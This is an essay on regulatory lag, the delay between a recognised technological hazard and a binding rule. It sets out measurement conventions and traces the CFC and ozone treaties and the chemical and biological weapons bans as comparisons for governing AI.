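# How long it takes to get from a recognized technological hazard to a binding rule, and what that suggests for AI

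## How the time from hazard to rule is measured

Regulatory lag is the time between the public recognition of a hazard and the first rule that binds the people or firms who cause it. It has become a pressing issue for artificial intelligence (AI), where warnings are plentiful and binding rules are few and recent. Earlier technologies offer a comparison. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the refrigerant and spray-can gases that thin the ozone layer), chemical and biological weapons, recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms), nuclear tests and social media all drew public warnings, and governments eventually wrote at least some rules for each. How long they took depends on the case and also, to an awkward degree, on how one measures it.

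A binding rule is a law, regulation or treaty obligation whose breach has legal consequences. Guidelines, codes of conduct and company pledges are "soft law", which no court or regulator can enforce directly. Soft law can still have some effect. For instance, leading journals expect the stem cell research they publish to have followed agreed standards. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gives that example in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). But he also reports that he and a colleague examined 634 soft-law programs for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for making sure commitments were kept. A pledge without such a mechanism is a poor endpoint for measuring the time from hazard to rule.

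### Two claims that the durations can test

Much of the interest in regulatory lag comes from what legal scholars call the pacing problem: technology changes faster than the law can follow. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) argue that the gap is widening because science and technology are speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts have slowed down in recent decades. In one of their examples, the US Congress tied its clean-air requirements to a particular standard for ground-level ozone, a component of smog. It made no allowance for a change in that standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. People now say much the same about AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts month-to-month gains in capability with major legislation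 that typically takes years. Most respondents to *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, expected AI to outpace governments' capacity to regulate over the next decade. Dated cases can test whether legal institutions really have slowed, which a survey of expectations cannot do. If they have, recent hazards should wait longer for a binding rule than older ones did.

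David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a different difficulty in 1980. While a technology is young enough to steer easily, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling (2018) in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The Collingridge dilemma therefore predicts late rules even from a legislature that works quickly. It is hard to test because, as Liebert and Schmidt (2010) point out in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, he was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares the dilemma with some forty years of experience of pollution, nuclear power and aviation, and concludes that the tension is real but less disabling than its starkest form implies. New technologies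 often do their damage through familiar mechanisms, such as the emissions from burning fuel, so regulators need not wait for decades of experience to understand them. Control still tends to arrive late and then catch up. For example, millions of dirty cars were on the road before governments made anyone clean them up. Catching up later is good enough only where the delay does no lasting harm, and some natural systems collapse suddenly or permanently. Collingridge himself recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that people can later correct.

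### Where the clock starts and where it stops

Testing either claim requires choosing a start date and an end date. A hazard's history usually includes four plausible starting events and five plausible end events. The table defines each event and gives its date in an invented case, in which a flame retardant used in furniture turns out to damage the liver.

| Event | Start or end | What counts | Year in the invented case |
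|---|---|---|---|
| First scientific warning | Start | A published work identifies the hazard and gives evidence for it | 0 |
| First official acknowledgement | Start | A government or public body states that the hazard is real | 4 |
| Voluntary pause | End | Makers or researchers stop, wholly or partly, without a legal duty to do so | 6 |
| First visible harm | Start | People suffer damage that others can see and trace to the technology | 7 |
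| First wide public alarm | Start | The hazard becomes a sustained subject of news and protest | 8 |
| First national law | End | A binding rule enters into force in any one country | 9 |
| Treaty signature | End | Governments settle and sign a text, which does not yet bind them to its terms | 14 |
| Entry into force | End | The treaty becomes law for the states that have joined it, usually once a set number have ratified | 17 |
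| Date of application | End | Makers must actually comply | 20 |

The first national law came 2 years after the first visible harm and 9 years after the first scientific warning. The treaty's obligations began to apply 20 years after that warning. An industry lawyer could defend the 2-year figure and a campaigner the 20-year figure, both with correct dates. A few of the twenty possible pairs of start and end points give negative numbers. For example, the makers paused sales two years before the public became alarmed.

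Medical researchers have had this problem with real data. They often say that research evidence takes 17 years on average to reach clinical practice, and three studies did arrive at that figure. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, checked what each had measured. One measured the time from original research to use in practice, another followed successive generations of papers on the care of newborns, and the third measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale, so their agreement was a coincidence. Morris and his colleagues found that few of the 23 papers they reviewed were comparable. They also found that the first of the three studies had added up other researchers' figures for separate stages, one of which was a range of 6 to 13 years. With that range included, the total is 17 to 23 years.

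Studies of AI law also measure the time in different ways. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) counts from a bill's proposal to its enactment. An act to train US government purchasing staff in AI took 445 days, and a section of a flood-observation act that mentions AI as a possible research priority took 664. The paper compares these figures with the gap of less than 100 days between OpenAI's models GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but they leave out however many years passed before anyone drafted a bill. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) counts 610 days from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the entry into force of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission had proposed that law in April 2021, 19 months before this count begins. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* likewise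 starts from the announcement of a new capability, whether or not anyone has called it dangerous.

### The convention for the cases that follow

The count for CFCs, weapons, recombinant DNA, nuclear tests, social media and AI starts at the first credible public warning. A warning is credible if it identifies the particular hazard and gives evidence or reasoning that others can check. It is public if people outside the laboratory, company or ministry could have read it, so a firm's secret study of its own product does not start the count. The warning is often a scientific paper, but it can be an official statement or an event that caused obvious harm, if that came first.

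This starting point is preferable to the others for two reasons. Some hazards lead to rules before they have visibly hurt anyone, so a count from first harm can't measure those cases. Public alarm often comes shortly before a law and helps to cause it, so a count from the alarm will look short no matter how long the warning had been ignored.

This choice is also vulnerable to hindsight. Historians who know the outcome can nearly always find an earlier paper that hinted at it. In the review by Morris and colleagues, one study traced the electrocardiogram back to its earliest published roots and arrived at 306 years. Requiring a warning about the particular hazard excludes such remote precursors, but people can still disagree about whether the first paper was strong enough to act on. Each case therefore also has one alternative starting point, usually the first official acknowledgement or the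 first visible harm.

The time is measured separately to four end points: the first national rule, signature, entry into force and application. For a law, "signature" means the date on which the legislature adopts the final text. A case may lack some of these end points, since not every hazard has a treaty. Only a binding rule counts as an end point, so voluntary pauses are recorded but do not end the measurement. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) similarly does not count public statements or preliminary consultations as the end of the lag for robots, but does count the opening of a formal regulatory review or the funding of help for displaced workers.

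One country's rule can leave people elsewhere unprotected, so the date of the first national rule is not enough on its own, though it would be simpler to report. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* covers 95 medicines withdrawn because of deaths. Reportedly, only 26 of them (27%) were withdrawn in every country that had sold them, and 16 stayed on sale somewhere after at least two other countries had withdrawn them. A treaty can partly close such gaps, but it too binds only the states that join.

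None of the four figures measures whether a rule is any good. A country can have a short lag and still end up with a weak law, or one that soon goes out of date. Marchant says in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* that a statute meant to last 20 years, for a technology that regulators do not yet understand, might be obsolete in six months.

### Unfinished cases and the choice of comparison

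Some hazards have no binding rule yet, so only a minimum lag can be given for them. Marchant recalled in 2021 that he had taken part in discussions 15 years earlier in which some people insisted that only hard law could govern nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. The United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology in 2021, so the lag counted from those discussions was at least 15 years.

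Statisticians call a hazard that still has no rule right-censored. The term is common in medical research, where a study often ends while some of its patients are still alive. *Survival Analysis Part I* explains that the recorded survival time for those patients is shorter than the true time by an unknown amount. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* warns that durations look too short if unfinished cases are either left out or treated as if they had just ended. Suppose that three hazards got their rules after 3, 6 and 9 years, and that two more have gone 25 and 30 years without one. Leaving out the unfinished pair gives an average of 6 years. Treating them as if their rules had arrived today gives 14.6 years, which is still too low because both waits are continuing. Better methods exist, most commonly the Kaplan–Meier estimator, but even these cannot show when the hazard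 that has gone 30 years without a rule will get one. Some hazards will never get a rule, for instance because the makers abandon the product before any government acts.

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to a new one to learn from, and the typical duration in that set is its base rate. The difficulty lies in deciding which cases to include. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* gives a median of 6 years between the first report of an adverse reaction and the first withdrawal. For drugs launched after 1960 the median is 3 years, so choosing the narrower class halves the estimate. The shorter median would be evidence against the pacing problem if it meant that regulators had become quicker, but some of the difference may be due to censoring, because recent drugs can show only short intervals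 so far. A drug that went on sale in 1990 and is withdrawn in 2040, for example, cannot appear in a sample that ends in the 2010s.

The same choice arises for AI, with fewer cases to choose from. If AI is most like an industrial pollutant, CFCs are the natural guide. Its military uses suggest a comparison with the arms treaties, and its spread through consumer products suggests one with social media. The cases that come to mind are also a biased sample. People remember the ozone layer partly because its depletion led to a treaty, and a list of famous hazards will tend to leave out those that were never regulated.

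## CFCs and the ozone layer, 1974 to 1989

CFCs, which are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, came into use around 1930 to replace flammable or toxic refrigerants. According to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, DuPont's brand, Freon, had 15% of the refrigerant market by 1938. DuPont then found that Freon worked well as a propellant, and by 1968 companies were selling 2.3 billion CFC spray cans a year. Other firms used CFCs to blow foam and clean electronic parts.

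CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they react with hardly anything. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where such stable gases end up, and published their answer in *Nature* on 28 June 1974. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out of the air, and the sunlight that reaches the ground does not break them up. They drift upward for years until they reach the stratosphere, which holds most of the world's ozone. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms to the molecule, and it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. At heights of about 20 to 40 kilometers, ultraviolet light is strong enough to knock a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule. Two reactions follow:

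Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule. The second uses up a free oxygen atom that might have formed new ozone, and releases the chlorine atom, which can then repeat the cycle. Chlorine is therefore a catalyst, and a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it.

Molina and Rowland estimated that the two main CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, and that at the production rates of the time, concentrations would eventually reach 10 to 30 times their existing level. They also noted that because the gases rise slowly, any damage would keep getting worse for some time after it was first detected, and recovery could take decades even if emissions fell.

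Nobody had measured any loss of ozone in 1974, so the warning rested on laboratory chemistry and calculations. It still meets the standard for a starting date because it identified a particular hazard and gave reasoning that other chemists could check. Earlier work does not meet it because James Lovelock had detected CFCs in the open air but thought them harmless, and Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had described the chlorine reactions without tying them to CFCs.

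### The aerosol bans

Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to restrict. They accounted for about half of American CFC use, and a deodorant maker could switch to a pump, a roll-on or another propellant without much trouble. In June 1975, one year after the paper, Oregon's legislature banned CFC sprays starting in March 1977. That month, the household-products firm S. C. Johnson also announced that it would give up CFC propellants, and a US federal task force concluded that there was good reason for concern about them. The task force's report is the first official acknowledgement of the hazard in this case. DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, but it disputed that such evidence existed.

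In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required warning labels on CFC sprays. This was arguably the first federal rule, though it let firms keep using the gas. On 17 March 1978 the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published final rules banning nearly all CFC propellants, with exceptions for uses they judged essential. Firms had to stop making CFCs for sprays by 15 October. The final rules were published 3.7 years after the 1974 paper and took effect 4.3 years after it. Sweden's government had announced its own ban in January 1978, so the time to the first national rule is nearly the same for either country.

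Four years is quick for a hazard that nobody had yet observed, but that figure covers only sprays. American firms could still use CFCs in refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam, and as solvents. In October 1980 the EPA gave notice that it might cap these uses too, but it dropped the matter after Ronald Reagan became president. It did not issue a rule on them until August 1988, when it acted to carry out the Montreal Protocol. That was 14.1 years after the warning, more than three times the lag for sprays.

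### From Vienna to Montreal

International work began early but produced little for a decade. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) held a conference in March 1977 that adopted a plan of action on the ozone layer, and formal negotiations followed in 1981, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The main dispute was about what to restrict, and each side wanted a rule that would put most of the cost on the other. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban CFC sprays, which several of them had already done. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which it already had and which left its factories room to grow.

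Delegates settled for a treaty without cuts and signed the final act on 22 March 1985 (UNEP, *Vienna Convention Final Act*, 1985). The convention's general obligations, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's online text of *Article 2*, require states to take "appropriate measures" against human activities that harm the ozone layer or are likely to. States must also cooperate in observation, research and the exchange of information, and adopt suitable laws or policies, but only according to their means and capabilities. The convention sets no limit on any substance, no timetable and no figure for testing compliance. CFCs appear only in an annex, among the chemicals that states should study. The convention is binding law, but it did not require anyone to make less CFC, so it does not count here as the first binding treaty rule. The delegates also passed a resolution asking UNEP to continue working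 toward a protocol on CFCs and to call a conference to adopt one, if possible in 1987.

Eight weeks later, on 16 May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published the paper that revealed the ozone hole. It showed that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. Negotiations on a protocol resumed in December 1986. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in Montreal on 16 September 1987. HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the official British printing, states that it entered into force on 1 January 1989. Britain had ratified it 16 days earlier.

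The table shows the time to each step from the 1974 warning and from the ozone hole paper, which is the closest thing in this case to a first visible harm.

| Step | Date | Years from the 1974 warning | Years from the ozone hole paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon passes a spray-can ban | June 1975 | 1.0 | −9.9 |
| Oregon's ban applies | 1 March 1977 | 2.7 | −8.2 |
| US federal aerosol rules, final text | 17 March 1978 | 3.7 | −7.2 |
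| US makers must stop producing CFCs for sprays | 15 October 1978 | 4.3 | −6.6 |
| Vienna Convention signed | 22 March 1985 | 10.7 | −0.2 |
| Montreal Protocol signed | 16 September 1987 | 13.2 | 2.3 |
| Vienna Convention in force | 22 September 1988 | 14.2 | 3.4 |
| Montreal Protocol in force | 1 January 1989 | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| First CFC limit applies to developed countries | 1 July 1989 | 15.0 | 4.1 |
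| First CFC limit applies to developing countries | 1 July 1999 | 25.0 | 14.1 |

Counting from the first official acknowledgement in June 1975 takes about a year off every figure in the third column, which makes little difference to the lags for the treaties. Counting from the discovery of the ozone hole cuts a 13-year wait to little more than two years and gives the American aerosol rules a lag of minus seven years, because they came before the discovery.

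### A modest treaty that states could tighten

The protocol that governments signed in 1987 limited CFCs but did not ban them. Developed countries had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 20% below that level from mid-1993 and 50% below from mid-1998. They also had to freeze consumption of three halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries with low consumption could delay these steps for ten years and use more CFCs in the meantime. Parties also had to restrict trade in the controlled substances with countries that had not joined, which made staying out expensive.

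Halving the use of gases that last up to 150 years would not have stopped chlorine from building up in the stratosphere. The protocol worked because it included a procedure for changing it. Its parties receive regular scientific and technical assessments and can respond with an adjustment or an amendment. An adjustment makes the schedule stricter for a substance the treaty already covers. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, adjustments enter into force automatically, so no national parliament has to ratify them. The original text allowed a two-thirds majority to impose an adjustment on the rest if that majority accounted for at least half of consumption. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

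They used both almost immediately. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC use in developed countries by 2000, and added ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and the solvent methyl chloroform. They also set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the CFC deadline forward to 1996 and added the pesticide methyl bromide and the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which many firms had adopted as milder substitutes for CFCs. They added a system of import and export licenses in Montreal in 1997 and controls on one more halon in Beijing in 1999. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced the HCFCs. HFCs do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Kigali entered into force in January 2019 and had 173 ratifications by July 2026, compared with 197 for each of the earlier amendments. World production and consumption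 of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

Enforcement took far longer than the cuts. The parties did not adopt a procedure for dealing with non-compliance until 1992. In November 2025, almost 37 years after the protocol came into force, they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs, the first time they had suspended a member's trading rights. The fund is still paying out, and the Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029.

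The length of the wait depends on which rule counts as the end point. The first binding limit on CFCs across the developed world took 15 years. The near-total ban that the chemistry made necessary took 21.5 years in developed countries, to January 1996, and developing countries had until 2010.

### Did the ozone hole cause the treaty?

In the popular account, scientists discovered the ozone hole, the public became alarmed, and governments acted within about two years. This is partly true. The first talks after the discovery produced cuts of half, after four years of earlier talks had produced none. The hole also shocked the experts, whose models had predicted a loss of a few percent over many decades, not a sudden collapse over Antarctica.

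But the order of events does not fit very well. Before the hole was public, the governments that met in Vienna had already asked for a protocol by 1987. This order is easy to get backwards. *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987), a commentary on a longer paper by Rowland and Molina, misdates the Vienna Convention to October 1985, by which time the hole could have prompted the convention as well.

When the negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, they did not know what had caused the ozone hole. Some scientists suspected chlorine, and others the solar cycle or a change in the winds. Research aircraft flying from southern Chile collected the decisive measurements that August and September, and the scientists announced their first results two weeks after the signing. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later described the protocol as a preventive measure, not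 a response to visible harm. He had some interest in saying so, since it makes the diplomats look farsighted. The political scientist Karen Litfin gives the hole a larger role. She argues that it proved nothing about CFCs at the time but made waiting much harder to defend. Her account seems plausible, because ministers can be frightened by something that their scientists have not yet explained.

A different explanation for the timing is American law. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to damage the stratosphere and endanger health, without waiting for proof. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency for failing to do so, and the settlement gave the EPA until November 1987 to decide on further CFC rules. American producers therefore faced a possible national rule with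 or without a treaty. They had already lost the market for sprays while their European competitors kept theirs, and a treaty would at least restrict those competitors too.

The industry changed its position in September 1986. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented American producers and users, supported an international limit on the growth of CFC production, and DuPont, the world's largest producer, did the same within days. This removed the main domestic opposition before the protocol talks resumed. But DuPont did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, six months after the protocol was signed, when a panel of scientists reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too.

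By 1986 DuPont knew that replacing CFCs was feasible, which made limits easier to accept, but it needed the limits before it would invest in substitutes. It had looked for alternatives in the late 1970s and largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation began to seem unlikely. In 1986 it told officials that it could have substitutes for the main remaining uses in about five years, if regulation made them worth selling. Some writers explain the change by saying that DuPont had substitutes ready and wanted a ban to create a market for them, which overstates how ready the substitutes were. Substitutes affected the speed of regulation in other cases as well. For CFCs, they explain the early aerosol bans better than the treaty, because a spray-can maker in 1975 could already buy a replacement.

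These causes are hard to separate. The industry changed its position 16 months after the ozone hole paper, so the hole may have been part of the reason. The lawsuit and the Vienna resolution came before the paper, so the hole cannot have influenced them. Without the hole, there would probably still have been a protocol in the late 1980s, but a weaker one, perhaps a freeze or a worldwide ban on sprays. The hole's influence on the London agreement of 1990 is much clearer, because by then scientists had traced the hole to chlorine.

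When the ozone hole was reported in May 1985, governments already had eleven years of research, a set of national bans and a framework convention to build on. The 2.3 years from that report to the treaty therefore understate the regulatory lag for CFCs, and they are poor evidence that governments act fast once damage is plain. A treaty might take much longer for a hazard that becomes visible without that preparation.

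### The state of the ozone layer

The countries in the protocol have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. The atmosphere has responded slowly, as Molina and Rowland said it would. Levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000, 26 years after the warning and 11 years after the protocol came into force. They have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a report from the UN's weather agency, WMO. The report also cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which projects that if current policies stay in place, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment is scheduled for the end of 2026, according to *Scientific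 Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from the US atmospheric agency, NOAA.

The hole's size in a single year is a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the increase to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. The 2026 hole would have been at least a million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been as high as they were in 2000.

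Some of the remaining damage comes from gaps in the rules. The protocol's limits do not count CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for other products. Some of this feedstock leaks, and the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the 2022 assessment found larger leaks than expected. *Repair delayed* (2026), an article in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, reports new research suggesting that feedstock emissions and space debris could delay recovery by up to a decade. The parties put off decisions on feedstock at their November 2025 meeting.

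The protocol still does not cover nitrous oxide, which comes largely from fertilized soil. Chemists have known since the early 1970s that it leads to ozone loss. In July 2026 Lesotho called it the last ozone-depleting substance without controls and asked for a scientific and technical assessment, then withdrew the proposal before the meeting ended.

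## Chemical and biological weapons, 1899 to 1997

The first limits on CFCs came years after the warning, but governments signed a treaty against poison gas shells in 1899, almost 16 years before any army released gas on a large scale. The treaty was in force when the First World War began, yet gas killed nearly 100,000 people in that war, according to UNODA, the United Nations office for disarmament.

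### A ban on gas shells

Twenty-six states met at The Hague in 1899, mainly to limit the size of their armies and arsenals. They could not agree on that, but they wrote down some of the laws of war and issued a short declaration on gas. In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* (ICRC treaty database), the parties promised not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The promise applied only in a war between parties and lapsed as soon as a state that had not joined the declaration entered the war on either side.

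The same conference banned poison and poisoned weapons without discussion. Gas was more controversial because, as Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the delegates did not think of it as poison. They associated poison with natural substances and a primitive past, and gas with modern chemistry. The American naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that gas shells were untried and might decide a future war without causing needless suffering. The United States refused to sign. Britain also held back, arguing that the declaration now lacked consensus, but joined in 1907. Germany, France and Belgium had joined by September 1900, according to the list of parties in the Dutch government's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*.

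All four countries with armies at Ypres in the spring of 1915 were therefore parties to the declaration. German gunners had already exploited its wording in October 1914 by firing shells that contained an irritant powder as well as shrapnel, so that spreading gas was not the shells' "sole object". On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened the valves of more than 5,000 cylinders and let the wind carry some 150 tons of chlorine into the French lines. Because the troops had fired no projectile, Germany's defenders could argue that the declaration did not apply.

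Britain also released chlorine from cylinders that September. By 1916 both sides were firing shells filled with lethal gas, which the declaration plainly prohibited. The United States was not a party to the declaration, so when it entered the war in April 1917, the declaration stopped binding any country in that war.

The delegates of 1899 tried to control a weapon that did not yet exist. According to the Collingridge dilemma, control at that stage is easy but poorly informed, and the delegates guessed wrong about how armies would deliver gas. Better wording might not have saved many lives, though, because neither side kept even to the ban on shells once the fighting became desperate.

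### Ten years from Ypres to Geneva

Ypres is a safer starting point for the count than the 1899 debate because it was the first event to show plainly what gas could do. The delegates in 1899 identified the hazard, but no one had tested the weapon, so they had little evidence and Mahan could reasonably disagree with them. Counting from the 1899 declaration, the first official acknowledgement of the hazard, would add 15.7 years to every figure below.

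The first binding rule after Ypres was in the Treaty of Versailles, which took effect on 10 January 1920, 4.7 years after the attack. It forbade only Germany to make, hold or import chemical weapons, and the victors kept their own gas programs.

In 1920 Britain raised the question of gas at the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, and the League referred it to a commission of military officers. Zanders's book chapter *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* reports their answer. The officers called gas cruel, but no crueler than some other weapons if armies used it only against soldiers. They thought that a ban on production in peacetime would not prevent use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question.

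Five naval powers came close to a binding ban on gas warfare in Washington in 1922. An expert committee proposed allowing gas against military targets and protecting only centers of civilian population. The American delegation blocked that proposal, and on 6 February the five governments signed a treaty prohibiting all use of gas in war. France refused to ratify the treaty because it also restricted submarines, so the ban on gas never took effect.

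The next attempt began in May 1925 at a League conference on arms sales in Geneva, where the United States proposed restricting exports of war gases. The delegates could not find a way to distinguish those gases from the chemicals that ordinary industry needed. Countries without a chemical industry also objected that they would be unable to buy gas, while a hostile neighbor with large factories could make as much as it liked. Several delegates recognized that only a worldwide ban on making chemical weapons would remove this danger, but the conference had no mandate for disarmament. Instead, it put the wording of the failed Washington treaty into a separate protocol of about one page.

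Governments signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925, 10.2 years after the gas attack at Ypres. Its general entry into force was on 8 February 1928, 12.8 years after the attack. The conference took only six weeks. Most of the ten years before the signing went to finishing the war, settling the peace, and negotiating an agreement that failed because of a dispute over submarines.

### What the protocol left lawful

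The protocol bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but does not stop a state from inventing, making or storing them. It also works like a contract. Zanders points out that its parties "agree to be bound as between themselves", so it gave no protection to a state that had not joined, to a colony or to a rebel group. If one party used gas, its victim could lawfully use gas in return.

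Many governments made this explicit when they joined, in reservations stating that the protocol would bind them only toward other parties and would cease to bind them toward any state that broke it or whose allies did. With those reservations, the protocol was in effect a promise not to use gas first. A country that intended to keep that promise still had a reason to hold a stockpile, because the threat of retaliation deterred others from using gas first.

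Although the protocol entered into force in 1928, it binds each state only from the day that state ratifies, and some major states joined decades later. Japan signed in 1925 and ratified in 1970. The United States, which had proposed the ban, did not become a party until April 1975. That was 60 years after Ypres, almost five times the interval between Ypres and the protocol's entry into force.

How much the protocol restrained anyone is disputed. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s although both countries were parties, and Japan, not yet a party, used gas in China. In Europe, the main armies of the Second World War held large stocks but did not use them on the battlefield. Germany had also discovered nerve agents, far deadlier than chlorine, and the protocol left it free to manufacture them. Fear of retaliation explains this pattern well, since Ethiopia and China could not reply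 in kind, whereas Britain and Germany could. The law may still have contributed. Zanders argues that the protocol made chemical weapons marginal in military planning, because governments found it hard to justify spending on weapons they had promised not to use first. His argument applies better to peacetime budgets than to wartime decisions.

The protocol also did not prevent these weapons from spreading after 1945. UNODA reports that an estimated 25 states were developing a chemical weapons capability by the 1970s and 1980s. Iraq, a party to the protocol since 1931, used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s and then against its own Kurdish population.

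### A verified ban on possession

The states that met in Geneva in 1925 had expected to deal with possession at a general disarmament conference. That conference opened in 1932 and collapsed after Germany left, but one idea from a British draft of 1933 lasted. It was an early version of the general purpose criterion, which treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in amounts that fit that purpose. This gave diplomats a way around the problem that had defeated the trade proposal in 1925, because the same tank of chlorine could be lawful at a waterworks and unlawful in an arsenal. The criterion also covers newly invented poisons.

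Serious talks on a chemical treaty began much later. UNODA says they lasted 12 years, which fits a start in 1980, when negotiators in Geneva formed a working group on chemical weapons. Diplomats had been discussing a ban since the late 1960s, so the total is more than 20 years if those discussions count. The main obstacle throughout was inspection. Any large chemical plant might be able to make weapons, and governments were reluctant to open private factories and military bases to foreigners. The Soviet Union did not accept the principle of inspections on its territory until 1987. Meanwhile, Iraq's attacks had shown that the existing rule did not prevent the use of chemical weapons, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the remaining resistance to a treaty.

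The final steps went quickly. According to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists, the United States accepted the chairman's draft on 23 July 1992, and the chairman offered a package of changes to satisfy other governments on 7 August. The negotiating conference adopted the text on 3 September. States began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in Paris on 13 January 1993. It entered into force on 29 April 1997, 180 days after the 65th ratification and 82 years after the attack at Ypres.

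Under the CWC, members may never develop, make, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, whatever anyone else does. They must declare their stocks and destroy them under inspection by a permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which also inspects ordinary chemical plants. A member that suspects another can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. No member used this power in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

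Destroying the stockpiles took much longer than planned. The original deadline was April 2007, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed the world's last declared stockpile in July 2023. The lag from Ypres to that point is 108 years.

### Biological weapons and the separate treaty

During the First World War, German agents tried to infect animals in enemy and neutral countries, and the press widely reported the discovery of vials of germs in the German legation in Bucharest. The League of Nations later asked bacteriologists whether armies could use disease as a weapon. They considered it a possibility for the future, not an immediate threat. In 1924 the League approved a report containing their assessment and recommended that its members publish it. That report is the best point from which to count the time to a binding rule, because it described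 the particular hazard and gave expert reasoning that other scientists could check.

In 1925 Poland pressed for a ban on germ warfare. It had just had epidemics of typhus, cholera and influenza, and it feared that Soviet Russia was preparing to spread disease deliberately. The draft of the Geneva Protocol left out germ weapons, so on 8 June the head of the Polish delegation, General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, appealed to the conference to put them back. He argued that microbe cultures were cheap and easy to make in secret, that they would multiply by themselves, and that one man with a small container could cause an epidemic. No delegate objected, and nine days later governments signed a ban on bacteriological warfare, about a year after the League's report.

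Japan signed the protocol but still carried out the first large biological attacks of the century. Its army ran a research program in occupied China, where it killed prisoners in experiments, and in October 1940 its aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on the city of Ningbo, killing about a hundred people. Japan had not ratified the protocol and so was not legally breaking it, which is why Zanders is correct that no party has ever gone back on the ban on biological warfare.

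For four decades diplomats treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject, until Britain proposed separating them in 1968. Britain argued that talks on chemical weapons had stalled because some armies still valued them and governments could not agree on inspections, while biological weapons were slow, unpredictable and of doubtful military use. The Soviet Union and its allies at first opposed the split because a treaty on biological weapons alone might remove the pressure to deal with chemical ones. They gave way in 1971. Their worry had some basis, since the chemical treaty took another 21 years to negotiate.

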